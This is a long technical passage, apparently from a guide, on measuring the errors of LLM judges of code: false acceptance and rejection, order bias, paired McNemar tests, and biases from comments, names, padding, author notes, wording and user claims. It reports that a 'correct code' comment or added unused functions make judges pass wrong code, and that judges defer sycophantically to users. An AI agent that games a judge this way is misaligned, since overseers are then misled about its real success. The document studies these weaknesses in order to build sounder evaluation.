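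Jin and Chen then used the judges' proposed fixes to check the rejections. When a judge rejected a program and supplied a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or failed, they reversed the rejection. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, and false acceptance rose only slightly for most models. But much of the improvement comes from having the benchmark's tests, which already separate most correct programs from buggy ones, so a team without them would probably see a smaller improvement.

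The size of the prompt effect is also uncertain. Under the full prompt, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 36.0% in the main experiment but 46.0% in the baseline for the fix experiment. A difference of a few points between prompts is therefore weak evidence of a prompt effect, though the changes for GPT-4o are much larger. Ambiguous requirements may also explain some of the rejections.

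### How the model and the prompt shift the balance

The two studies differ in many ways that could affect the balance between the errors. Jin and Chen showed the judges a complete function and its requirement, with a known fault in the buggy version. Li showed them a fragment of a large project, and the faults were mistakes an agent had made while trying to solve an issue. Such a patch may look reasonable even though it breaks something the judge wasn't shown. The studies also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the code.

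Whether a judge writes its reasoning before or after its verdict may also matter. Li's judges wrote their reasoning first, while Jin and Chen's full prompt put the verdict first. If a model has no hidden reasoning, an explanation written after the verdict can't improve it. The rest of the prompt, which describes at length what to do if the answer is no, can still affect the verdict. This might be why the full prompt made judges stricter without making them more accurate, but nobody has tested this by reversing the order in the same experiment.

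Changing only the model can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. With Li's patch prompt, GPT-6 Sol passed far fewer wrong patches than GPT-5 mini but rejected more correct ones. The gap was much larger on the customer-service conversations from tau-bench. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the failed conversations and rejected 19% of the successful ones, while GPT-6 Sol passed 7% of the failed ones and rejected 79% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol rejected so many successful conversations partly because of the policy rule that the database reward does not check.

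A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will tend to pass wrong code or reject correct code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarises earlier work in which smaller or open models often passed incorrect code. But Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Jin and Chen's study, rejected 57.3% of the correct HumanEval programs even under the direct prompt, more than any other model.

Newer models also differ in this way. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra classified outputs as accurate or inaccurate with almost the same accuracy, 96.2% and 96.1%, but their "leniency" was 82.4% and 44.3%. Based on the published counts, leniency appears to mean the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. If so, about 56 of Claude's 68 errors were false acceptances, compared with about 31 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 70. These results may not carry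 over to code, but they show why a team that replaces its judge with an equally accurate one should measure both error rates again.

### Choosing between two candidates

A judge that picks the better of two programs has no cutoff to set, so it can't be too strict or too lenient in the same way. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. The pairs came from programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and tests or known outputs determined which candidate was correct.

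The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation, the judge chooses between two solutions to a problem. In code repair, it also sees a broken program and its error message, and chooses between two repairs. In test generation, it chooses between two test cases, each consisting of an input and an expected output. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
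|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |

The first four models in the table write out long reasoning before they answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't. Long reasoning mattered more than size or training as a judge. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 65.6% over the three tasks, while Self-Taught, a 70-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, averaged 56.4%.

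Jiang and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For some judges, accuracy differed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct candidate came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second candidate on all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the least order bias. Averaging keeps such a preference from inflating the score, since a judge that always chooses the second candidate gets exactly 50%. But a verdict from a single comparison may still depend on the order. Running the comparison in both orders and treating a changed answer as undecided is safer, though it requires twice as many comparisons.

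Later work also found order effects. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compared overall accuracy with a score that takes the order of the candidates into account. The gap was 8–24% for general models from outside providers and 10–45% for models fine-tuned as judges. Accuracy here meant agreement with human preference, so these figures don't show how often order makes a judge choose failing code.

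Scoring each program separately would avoid the order problem, but the candidates often get the same score. When Jiang and colleagues had ten open models score solutions from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B scored the correct solution higher in 46.1% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and the rest were ties. If ties were broken by a coin flip, QwQ-32B would choose correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw the two solutions together.

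Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When twelve judges saw only the code, they averaged 79.5% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This resembles Li's finding if Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest programmer of the three, but it is weaker evidence because Jiang and colleagues, unlike Li, didn't compare different models' code on the same problems. A pair exists only if the model solved the problem in some attempts and failed in others, so a stronger model's pairs tend to come from harder problems.

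A high score on such pairs doesn't show that a judge is reliable on other tasks either. *DevBench* (2026) chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly for its accuracy of about 75% on CodeJudgeBench, but used it to score single completions for relevance and helpfulness. *DevBench* therefore compared the model's scores with human scores for 450 completions and found a rank correlation of 0.81.

Later studies of newer models mostly report how often the judge's chosen program solves the problem, which depends on the candidates as well as the judge. In *JURIST* (2026), the programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected by pairwise voting solved 86.3% of the problems on the contest benchmark LiveCodeBench. A small model trained for this kind of selection reached 84.7% with the same candidates.

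On real repositories, using a judge to choose among attempts helped only a little. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Choosing at random would have solved 76.1% of the issues on average, and choosing perfectly would have solved 84.4%. The judge's choices solved 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice. Always taking Claude's patch would have solved 76.8%, or seven fewer of the 500 issues than the judge's choices.

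## Testing whether comments, names and padding in the code change the verdict

Judges may pass failed patches from strong agents more often because those patches are better written. A paired test checks whether appearance affects the verdict by giving the judge two versions of a program that behave identically but look different.

### Running the paired test

1. **Collect programs with reference labels**, both correct and wrong. Strip out existing comments, which might already influence the judge.
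2. **Make a copy of each program with one change to its appearance**, such as an added comment or new variable names. Claims made outside the code and comments that give the judge orders need tests of their own.
3. **Confirm that the copy behaves identically.** Compile it, run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. A wrong program must stay wrong in the same way. Passing tests doesn't prove equivalence, as *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) acknowledges about its own checks, so use many inputs.
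4. **Judge both versions in separate calls**, with the same prompt and settings.
5. **Count the verdicts that flip in each direction**, keeping correct and wrong programs apart.
6. **Judge the unchanged programs a second time** and count those flips too. They show how much the judge varies when nothing has changed.

Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 200 wrong programs. When a comment in each program says the code is correct, the judge accepts 104 of the same 200, so its false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 52%. This table pairs the judge's verdicts on each program with and without the comment.

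| | Accepted with comment | Rejected with comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted plain | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Rejected plain | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

McNemar's test ignores the 164 verdicts that stayed the same and looks only at the 36 flips. If the comment had no effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the expected split would be 18 to 18. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

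(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 16

If the comment had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 16 or more about 6 times in 100,000. The comment therefore almost certainly made the judge more lenient. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point rise runs from about 6 to 18 points. If fewer than about 25 verdicts flip, calculating the exact coin-toss probability is safer than using this formula.

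Some of the 36 flips are probably noise. When Li's judges reassessed 100 patches, between 9 and 14 verdicts changed, a rate that would give 18 to 28 flips among 200 programs. On average, this noise flips equally many verdicts in each direction, so it doesn't create a false shift towards acceptance. But McNemar's test can miss an effect that also goes both ways. If a comment produced 30 flips in each direction, the statistic would be zero, and only a comparison with the smaller number of flips in the rerun would reveal the effect.

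### Six changes to contest programs

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied six changes of this kind to programs that people had submitted to beginner contests on the website AtCoder. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems with one correct and one wrong solution each. The wrong solutions compiled but gave wrong answers. Six general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 read the problem and the code, wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict.

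The table shows how far each change moved accuracy on average, ignoring the sign. The figures for the "correct code" and expert comments are calculated from the published results.

| Change to the program | Average change in accuracy | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| A comment reading "correct code" | 16.2 points | Towards acceptance |
| Two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does | 15.3 points | Towards rejection |
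| A comment that a beginner wrote the code | 5.6 points | Towards rejection |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 4.3 points | Towards acceptance |
| One added function that the program never calls | 3.1 points | No clear direction |
| A comment that an expert wrote the code | 1.7 points | Towards acceptance for some judges |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 20.7% of the wrong C++ programs in their plain form and 36.5% when they began with the comment "correct code". The expert comment had much less effect, even though its templates also included a claim that the code was right. In C++, it slightly lowered the share of wrong programs that Claude accepted.

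Comments that misdescribed the code caused the most wrong rejections of correct programs. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs in their plain form but only 59.8% with these comments. In one published example, a judge repeated the false description in its reasoning to justify rejecting a correct program. A human reviewer might also object to such a comment, but the judges were asked only whether the code did the task.

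Moon and colleagues published accuracies rather than flip counts, so we can't run McNemar's test directly on their results. For Claude's wrong C++ programs, though, the totals are enough to test the change. The number accepted rose from about 41 to 73. Even if all 41 had flipped to rejection and 73 other programs had flipped to acceptance, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

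Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from chance. The expert comment reduced Claude's acceptances of correct C++ programs by 4.5 percentage points, or nine programs. Chance would rarely produce that drop if nine verdicts changed from accept to reject and none changed the other way, but it easily could if 25 changed to reject and 16 changed to accept. Moon and colleagues averaged three runs for the commercial models, which reduces the noise, but they didn't report how much the runs differed.

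The check that the altered programs still behaved the same was also fairly light. Moon and colleagues compiled the programs, and three of the researchers checked by hand that the model that wrote the misdescribing comments hadn't changed the code. Renaming, unlike adding comments, can change what these programs do, so running the renamed programs would have been a useful extra check.

### More approval or worse judgment

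A comment can make a judge more willing to approve all code, or worse at telling correct code from wrong code. Comparing how the comment changes acceptance of correct and wrong programs helps distinguish these effects. With the "correct code" comment, Claude accepted more wrong C++ programs, but its acceptance of correct ones also rose, from 65.2% to 81.8%. Its Youden index, which measures how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones, barely changed, from 0.445 to 0.453.

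The next table gives each judge's Youden index averaged over the five languages, calculated from the accuracies that Moon and colleagues published.

| Judge | Plain code | "Correct code" | Misdescribing comments | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
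| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The "correct code" comment mostly changed how willing the judges were to approve programs. The index rose for three judges that had rejected most or about half of the correct programs in their plain form, because the comment offset some of their excessive strictness. Comments that misdescribed the code lowered the index for all six judges.

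The Youden index doesn't separate the two effects perfectly, because it also depends on the judge's threshold for accepting a program. GPT-4o mini accepted only 18% of the correct programs that had misdescribing comments, so its index on those programs can't be above 0.18, however well it reads code. If the judge returns scores, comparing the AUROC on plain and altered code avoids this problem. If the scores rise but the AUROC stays the same, the judge has become more lenient without getting worse at ranking the programs.

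Greater leniency still matters when comparing agents. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks and Claude judges its work with the average error rates from this experiment. Its judged success rate would be about 48% with plain code and 64% if every program began with the comment "correct code". A team could compensate by raising the cutoff if every agent wrote that comment, but if only one did, its judged success rate would rise by about 16 percentage points without it solving any more tasks.

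In other cases, the comment left the judge almost unable to tell correct programs from wrong ones. When the comment was added to Python programs, Code Llama 34B, a model specialised for code, accepted all the correct ones and 98% of the wrong ones. It was already a poor judge without the comment, with a Youden index of 0.09.

### Longer names and more padding

Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the random names, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging Python code. One-letter names made the judge slightly stricter than the original names did. Longer names made it more lenient, and the effect tended to grow with length. Because the names were meaningless, the leniency can't have come from better descriptions of the variables.

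However, a judge may react to random strings because they look strange as names. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, instead has a language model choose new names that a developer might use. It also changes the code's structure, for example by storing the opposite of a true-or-false value and reversing it wherever the program reads it. To test how a judge handles ordinary differences in how programmers write code, a team should use changes like these and keep random strings as a stress test.

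Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, but adding several made Gemini more lenient.

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the wrong programs more than five times as long. The false acceptance rate rose by 17 points and the acceptance rate on correct programs by 10, so the Youden index fell from 0.43 to 0.36. The experiment can't show whether the judge responded to the length or to how sophisticated the code looked, because every added function contributes to both.

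### Writing test cases first

In another experiment with Gemini on Python, Moon and colleagues tested whether comments influence a judge less when it has to work through examples. They first had the model write at least three test cases, each with an input and an expected output. They then gave it the code and asked it to use these cases in its verdict. The model couldn't run the code, so it had to predict the output by reasoning.

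| Condition | Correct accepted, direct | Wrong accepted, direct | Correct accepted, tests first | Wrong accepted, tests first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 79.7% | 36.5% | 63.8% | 30.3% |
| "Correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| Misdescribing comments | 68.8% | 23.5% | 60.5% | 26.8% |
| Random names | 84.3% | 48.2% | 69.5% | 37.7% |

Having the judge write tests first reduced the effect of comments that misdescribed the code from more than 10 points to about 3. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the direct prompt. But the judge also became worse on plain code. It rejected 16 more of every 100 correct programs and accepted only 6 fewer of every 100 wrong ones, which lowered its Youden index from 0.43 to 0.34.

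The model may have written wrong expected outputs or made mistakes when tracing the code. Moon and colleagues didn't separate these causes. Their result is weak evidence about a judge that actually runs its tests, since a comment can't change what the program prints.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same test with 2026 models as judges. According to *Bias in the Loop*, the evidence on how the presentation of code affects judges is still often limited to isolated biases or single tasks.

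In the experiment closest to this question, Faros AI's *The effort halo* found that comments had almost no effect on a judge's scores. The judge scores patches from 0 to 1 against a checklist, which another model writes after exploring the repository. The company took patches that had failed their tests and changed only the comments. Neutral comments lowered the average score by 0.009, comments claiming that the patch was correct and complete raised it by 0.003, and removing the original comments lowered it by 0.006. None of these differences in score was statistically distinguishable from zero.

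This could mean that newer judges ignore comments, or that a checklist keeps the judge focused on the requirements. A few comments may also matter less in a large patch than in a short contest program. Scores for failed patches were already high in the company's wider data, with averages between 0.68 and 0.87 for seven models on SWE-bench Pro, so they may have had little room to rise. An average change near zero can also hide verdicts that flipped in opposite directions. Faros AI sells an evaluation product that uses this judge and doesn't name the models that did the judging, so the result needs independent confirmation.

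In another experiment, the company added logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches without changing the faulty logic. The average score fell by 0.05, mainly on checklist items about staying within the scope of the task. Logging and error handling change what a program does, and a reviewer may have good reason to object to them, so this isn't strictly an equivalence test.

Faros AI nevertheless believes that its judge responds to overall coding style, though it calls this explanation an inference. Failed patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.68 on average with the Agentless scaffold and 0.47 with SWE-agent. But a scaffold can also affect how close a failed patch comes to a real fix, so comparing patches from the same model doesn't isolate style.

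Variable names can still affect recent models on a related task. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used CruxEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can work out what short Python functions do. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.24% to about 76.4% when the variables were renamed, and to about the same score when the code was rewritten without changing its meaning. Across all the models, renaming lowered scores by an average of only 4.3 points, and the other frontier model in the study dropped less than GPT-5.2. CruxEval is public, so GPT-5.2 may have memorized some of its functions, which would also explain the drop.

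Different coding styles may also mislead different judges. *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* tested whether ten models could tell which of two equivalent Python snippets was faster. In all 92 pairs, the snippet that followed the usual Python conventions was slower. The best model chose correctly 79.3% of the time. Every model was almost always wrong, with high confidence, on at least one type of snippet, but the types differed between models. The task concerns speed rather than correctness, but these differences are a reason to repeat the paired test after replacing a judge.

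### Where judges and developers prefer different code

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* examined which features of real code are associated with a judge's choices. It collected about 500 developer choices in each of three settings, which were picking between two code completions, two edits or two chat answers. Thirteen judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then chose within the same pairs.

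The best judge in each setting agreed with the developer on 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chat answers, where guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude pairs where the judge changed its choice when the order was swapped. On 30 examples per setting, the majority choice of human annotators matched the developer's 83%, 67% and 70% of the time. With so few examples, the small gap between the judge and the annotators in chat could easily be chance.

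To find what the choices depended on, the researchers compiled criteria from human annotators and a language model. A language model then marked which candidate in each pair did better on each criterion. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weights. The weights differed significantly for eight criteria.

- **Completions:** judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was functionally and logically right, and less to whether it was explicit and clear.
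- **Edits:** judges again gave clarity less weight than developers did.
- **Chat answers:** judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem.

In one example, two completions started a function that processes daily stock prices. The first used a single loop for all the days, while the second set the first day's result explicitly and started the loop on the second day. Eight judges gave the same answer whichever completion was shown first, and five of them preferred the single loop, but the developer chose the other version.

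These results are associations. The candidates in a pair can differ in many ways, including whether they work, so a preference for longer explanations might partly reflect other differences between the answers. A paired test could check this by keeping the code fixed and lengthening only the explanation.

A judge that decides whether a patch works should give function more weight than a developer does when choosing a convenient completion. That extra weight is a fault when a team uses the judge to predict which code its developers will want to keep.

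## Testing whether claims in the request change the verdict

A judge usually receives more than the task and the code. A review tool may give it the pull request's description, the author's name and the result of an earlier scan, and the operator decides how to word the question. The paired test also works here if the tester changes one statement around the code instead of the code itself.

The results are harder to interpret than those for random variable names, because a claim in the request may be true and useful. For instance, a failed security scan is a good reason to suspect the code.

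### Sycophancy, anchoring and phrasing

| What the request contains | Example | Name of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion of the code | A user is certain that the code is clean | Sycophancy |
| Disagreement after the judge has answered | "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | Sycophancy |
| An earlier verdict | The code passed a security scan | Anchoring |
| A note about the author | A junior developer wrote the code | Halo effect |
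| A reworded question | "Is it toxic?" or "Is it non-toxic?" | Sensitivity to phrasing |

Only the first two are sycophancy in the strict sense, where the judge agrees with a belief that a person has stated. Anchoring pulls the judge towards a value or verdict it has already seen, whoever it came from. In a halo effect, an impression of one thing, such as the author's seniority, influences the judgment of another. A reworded question contains no claim for the judge to agree with.

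A judge may accept a claim because it is sycophantic or because the claim comes with a good argument. Evaluators can distinguish the two by making the same claim about correct and faulty code. A judge that weighs the evidence accepts the claim more often when it is true, while a purely sycophantic judge accepts it equally often either way.

### Notes about the author and earlier verdicts

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether C and C++ snippets were safe or vulnerable, using 435 vulnerable snippets and a benign counterpart for each. They added a note to the request, in either a reassuring or an alarming version. In one test, they attributed the code to either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's well-known vulnerability research team, or a newly hired junior developer. In a separate test, they told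 the model that an automated analysis had marked the code either SAFE or VULNERABLE.

For four of the judges, the table shows the percentage of snippets each flagged as vulnerable with the alarming note minus the percentage it flagged with the reassuring one.

| Judge | Author note, vulnerable code | Author note, benign code | Earlier verdict, vulnerable code | Earlier verdict, benign code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
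| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 | −9.3 | −10.9 |

GPT-5.2 flagged less code when notes from an earlier analysis called the code vulnerable, so a claim can push a judge's verdicts in the opposite direction.

Across all the models and cues, when judges flagged one percentage point more of the vulnerable code, they also flagged 0.994 points more of the benign code. The notes changed how willing the judges were to flag code, much as the "correct code" comment mostly changed how willing judges were to approve it. But these judges could barely tell vulnerable code from benign code. Only 49% to 55% of the snippets they flagged were vulnerable, and flagging at random would give 50%. A judge that can barely separate the two can do little except flag more or less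 of both, so the pattern may be weaker on easier code.

Claude flagged 12 vulnerable snippets only when the author note attributed them to a junior developer and 15 only when it attributed them to a security engineer, so the note's net effect was small. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out. However, these 27 flips are only 6% of the vulnerable snippets, and Li's judges changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts on identical requests, so ordinary inconsistency could explain the flips. GPT-5.2's flips were much more lopsided, at 5 and 23, which gives a McNemar statistic of 11.6.

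It's debatable whether reacting to such notes is a mistake. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a judge using the note sensibly would inspect the code more closely and find nothing wrong with the benign snippets, so the extra false alarms indicate bias. But when the code alone doesn't settle the verdict, a judge that relies on the earlier scan should flag more of everything, including some benign code. The notes carried no information, because each snippet received both versions, but nothing in the judge's input revealed this.

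The judges' explanations are better evidence of bias. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable snippets when they were attributed to the security engineer, but passed the same snippets when they were attributed to the junior developer and when no author was named. It identified the real vulnerability in two of the nine and gave a clearly wrong reason in five. In one case, its explanation was that the code might keep a pointer to memory that was no longer valid, but the real fault was an unchecked assumption that could crash the program.

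A judge that sees an earlier verdict isn't giving an independent second opinion, even if it uses that verdict sensibly. A team that wants an independent opinion should withhold the earlier verdict from the judge and combine the two results afterwards. Other work from March 2026 examined how context can bias automated code review.

**Hiding the author** is easy, and the neutral prompt used by Shahriar and colleagues, which named no author, gives a rough idea of the effect. Compared with that prompt, naming the security engineer as the author lowered detection by roughly 7 to 17 points for the two Llama models, Mistral and DeepSeek. Hiding the name recovers those vulnerabilities but also brings back the false alarms that the name had suppressed. Qwen3 Coder, Claude and Gemini detected fewer vulnerabilities on average with no author than with either kind of author. GPT-5.2 caught 16 fewer vulnerable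 snippets with no author than with the security engineer, although it gave the wrong explanation for some of the extra ones it caught when the engineer was named.

### The wording of the question

In another test, Shahriar and colleagues put a sentence about consequences before the same question. One version said that recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms, and the other warned that a missed vulnerability can lead to a security breach. All eight judges flagged more code after the warning. The share GPT-5.2 flagged rose by 21.5 percentage points for vulnerable snippets and 21.7 for benign ones.

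Most of the difference came from the sentence about false alarms, which lowered detection by an average of 25.4 points compared with the neutral prompt. The warning about breaches hardly changed detection. An operator who adds a line about the harm from false alarms may therefore get fewer of them but miss many vulnerabilities.

The researchers also changed the task itself. Asking the judge to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines lowered detection by 3.5 points compared with the neutral prompt, while asking it to identify potential violations raised detection by 16.1 points. But with the second prompt, the rise in false alarms exceeded the rise in detections by at least 9.3 points for Gemini, 3.2 for GPT-5.2 and 2.5 for Claude. Llama 3.3 was the only judge whose Youden index improved, by 1.2 points. Neutral wording is therefore the better default, unless missing a fault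 is much worse than reporting a false one.

Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance and looking for violations are different tasks. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges pairs of directly opposite questions, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. The tasks covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a response gives real help with a prohibited goal. None involved code. A judge contradicted itself if it gave the same answer to both questions in a pair.

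| Judge | Average share of contradictory answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% |

Some of the contradictions from the best judges may be ordinary inconsistency, so a team running this test should also ask one of the questions twice. A judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar items and 70.9% of the toxicity items.

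The Llama models tended to answer yes and OpenAI's models no. If this also holds for code, a judge that tends to answer no will be strict when asked whether a patch is correct and lenient when asked whether it is faulty.

**Asking both questions**, whether a patch is correct and whether it is faulty, exposes verdicts that depend on the wording. Hwang and colleagues measured the contradictions but didn't test how acting on them changes the error rates. An invented example shows the choice a team faces when the two answers conflict. The judge from the first section passes 54 of 60 correct patches and 20 of 40 wrong ones when asked whether each patch is correct. The team now also asks it whether each patch is faulty.

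| Answers to the two questions | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the patch | 48 | 12 |
| They contradict each other | 8 | 10 |
| Both count against the patch | 4 | 18 |

If the team accepts only the patches in the first row, the false acceptance rate falls from 50% to 30%, but the false rejection rate rises from 10% to 20%. If a person instead reviews the 18 contradictory cases and judges them all correctly, the false acceptance rate is still 30% and the false rejection rate is about 7%. Both options require twice as many calls to the judge, and neither catches the 12 wrong patches that the judge passes under both wordings.

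### Notes attached to one of two candidates

When a judge compares two programs, a note about one of them can change which one it picks. *Bias in the Loop* tested this on pairs of correct and incorrect candidates from CodeJudgeBench. Eleven versions of the prompt each added a short description of the candidates, for example that the first "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" while the second is hesitant. The code stayed the same. For two of the three judges, the researchers ran each comparison twice, once with the correct candidate first and once with it second.

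The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised for code, chose the first of two solutions to a programming problem. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Description of the first candidate | Chosen when correct | Chosen when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| Refined revision of a draft | 86.9% | 83.2% |
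| In line with an expert handbook | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30.4% | 27.9% |

The judge could barely tell correct code from wrong code even without a description, and when given one, it mostly followed the description. The note about tone also made its verdicts more repeatable. Two identical runs agreed on 58.6% of the pairs without the note and 86.1% with it, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

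The notes could also change which judge was more accurate. With the correct solution first and no note, the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (67.5% vs. 61.0%). When the note about a confident tone was added to the correct solution, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was more accurate (92.6% vs. 76.4%). When the note was on the wrong solution instead, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy dropped to 8.4%, while Qwen3-4B's was 66.9%.

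Averaging over both placements removes the reversal. Qwen3-4B scores about 71% to 72% with or without the note, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scores between 50% and 53%. This comparison is still flawed because Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and the accuracies leave out the rest.

*Bias in the Loop* also reports results for the third judge, a GPT model whose version it doesn't specify. The researchers tested GPT only with the correct candidate first. In all 36 published figures, its overall accuracy in that order is exactly Qwen3-4B's plus a constant for each task: 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for code repair and 19.03 for test generation. Separate tests of two models would not produce such a match, so the GPT results shouldn't be relied on until the match is explained.

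To remove this effect, a team comparing two agents has to delete descriptions such as "refined revision", or run each comparison twice, with the description on one candidate and then on the other. Swapping the order of the candidates doesn't remove it, because the description moves with its candidate.

### A user who insists that the code is clean

*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) reports the clearest test of sycophancy towards a claim about code. A code smell is a design problem that makes code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, rated the severity of four smells as none, minor, major or critical, with 175 samples for each smell.

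The researchers compared a neutral request with three misleading ones. In these, the user was completely confident that the code was clean, claimed that it followed all the SOLID principles (a well-known set of design rules), or reported that it had passed static analysis without warnings. They used two measures:

- **The decision flip rate** is the share of samples for which the prediction changes when the prompt changes.
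- **The false alignment rate** is defined as the number of incorrect agreements with the misleading prompt, divided by the number of misleading prompts.

Across both models, the misleading requests produced flip rates of 38% to 73% and false alignment rates of 79% to 100%. The table compares Qwen's results for the claim about static analysis with its results under the evidence-first prompt, which the researchers propose as a remedy.

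| Smell | Flip rate, misleading claim | Flip rate, evidence first | False alignment, misleading claim | False alignment, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (a class that does too much) | 51.4% | 16.0% | 95.4% | 42.9% |
| Feature envy (a method that mainly uses another class's data) | 72.6% | 20.0% | 100% | 45.1% |
| Data class (a class that only stores data) | 64.0% | 46.3% | 94.9% | 23.4% |
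| Long method | 52.6% | 26.9% | 100% | 69.1% |

The false alignment rate can't match its definition. A rate of 100% for feature envy means 175 agreements, but only 42 samples in the whole dataset have that smell, so most of those agreements were correct. The rate seems to count every answer of "none".

The flip rate also includes flips that corrected the judge's errors. Qwen answered "none" for all 175 feature-envy samples under the misleading claim, so the 127 flips must be samples it had flagged under the neutral prompt. At most 42 of them had the smell, so the misleading claim removed at least 85 false alarms, though it also made Qwen miss every real case.

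The misleading requests included both a claim and an instruction, such as an instruction to assign a severity of "none" to match the tool's results. A judge that complied may have been following the instruction rather than agreeing with the user. A cleaner test would state the user's opinion without an instruction.

**The evidence-first prompt** presents the user's statement as an unverified claim. The model then checks the code for a list of features and bases the severity on how many it finds. Qwen found a larger share of the real smells with this prompt than with the claim about static analysis. The share rose from 3% to 56% for blobs, from 0% to 39% for feature envy, from 2% to 35% for data classes and from 0% to 63% for long methods.

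But this prompt also led Qwen to report faults that didn't exist. Only 18% of the data-class smells it reported were real, and only 35% of the feature-envy ones. Moon and colleagues saw a similar drawback when their judge wrote test cases before its verdict.

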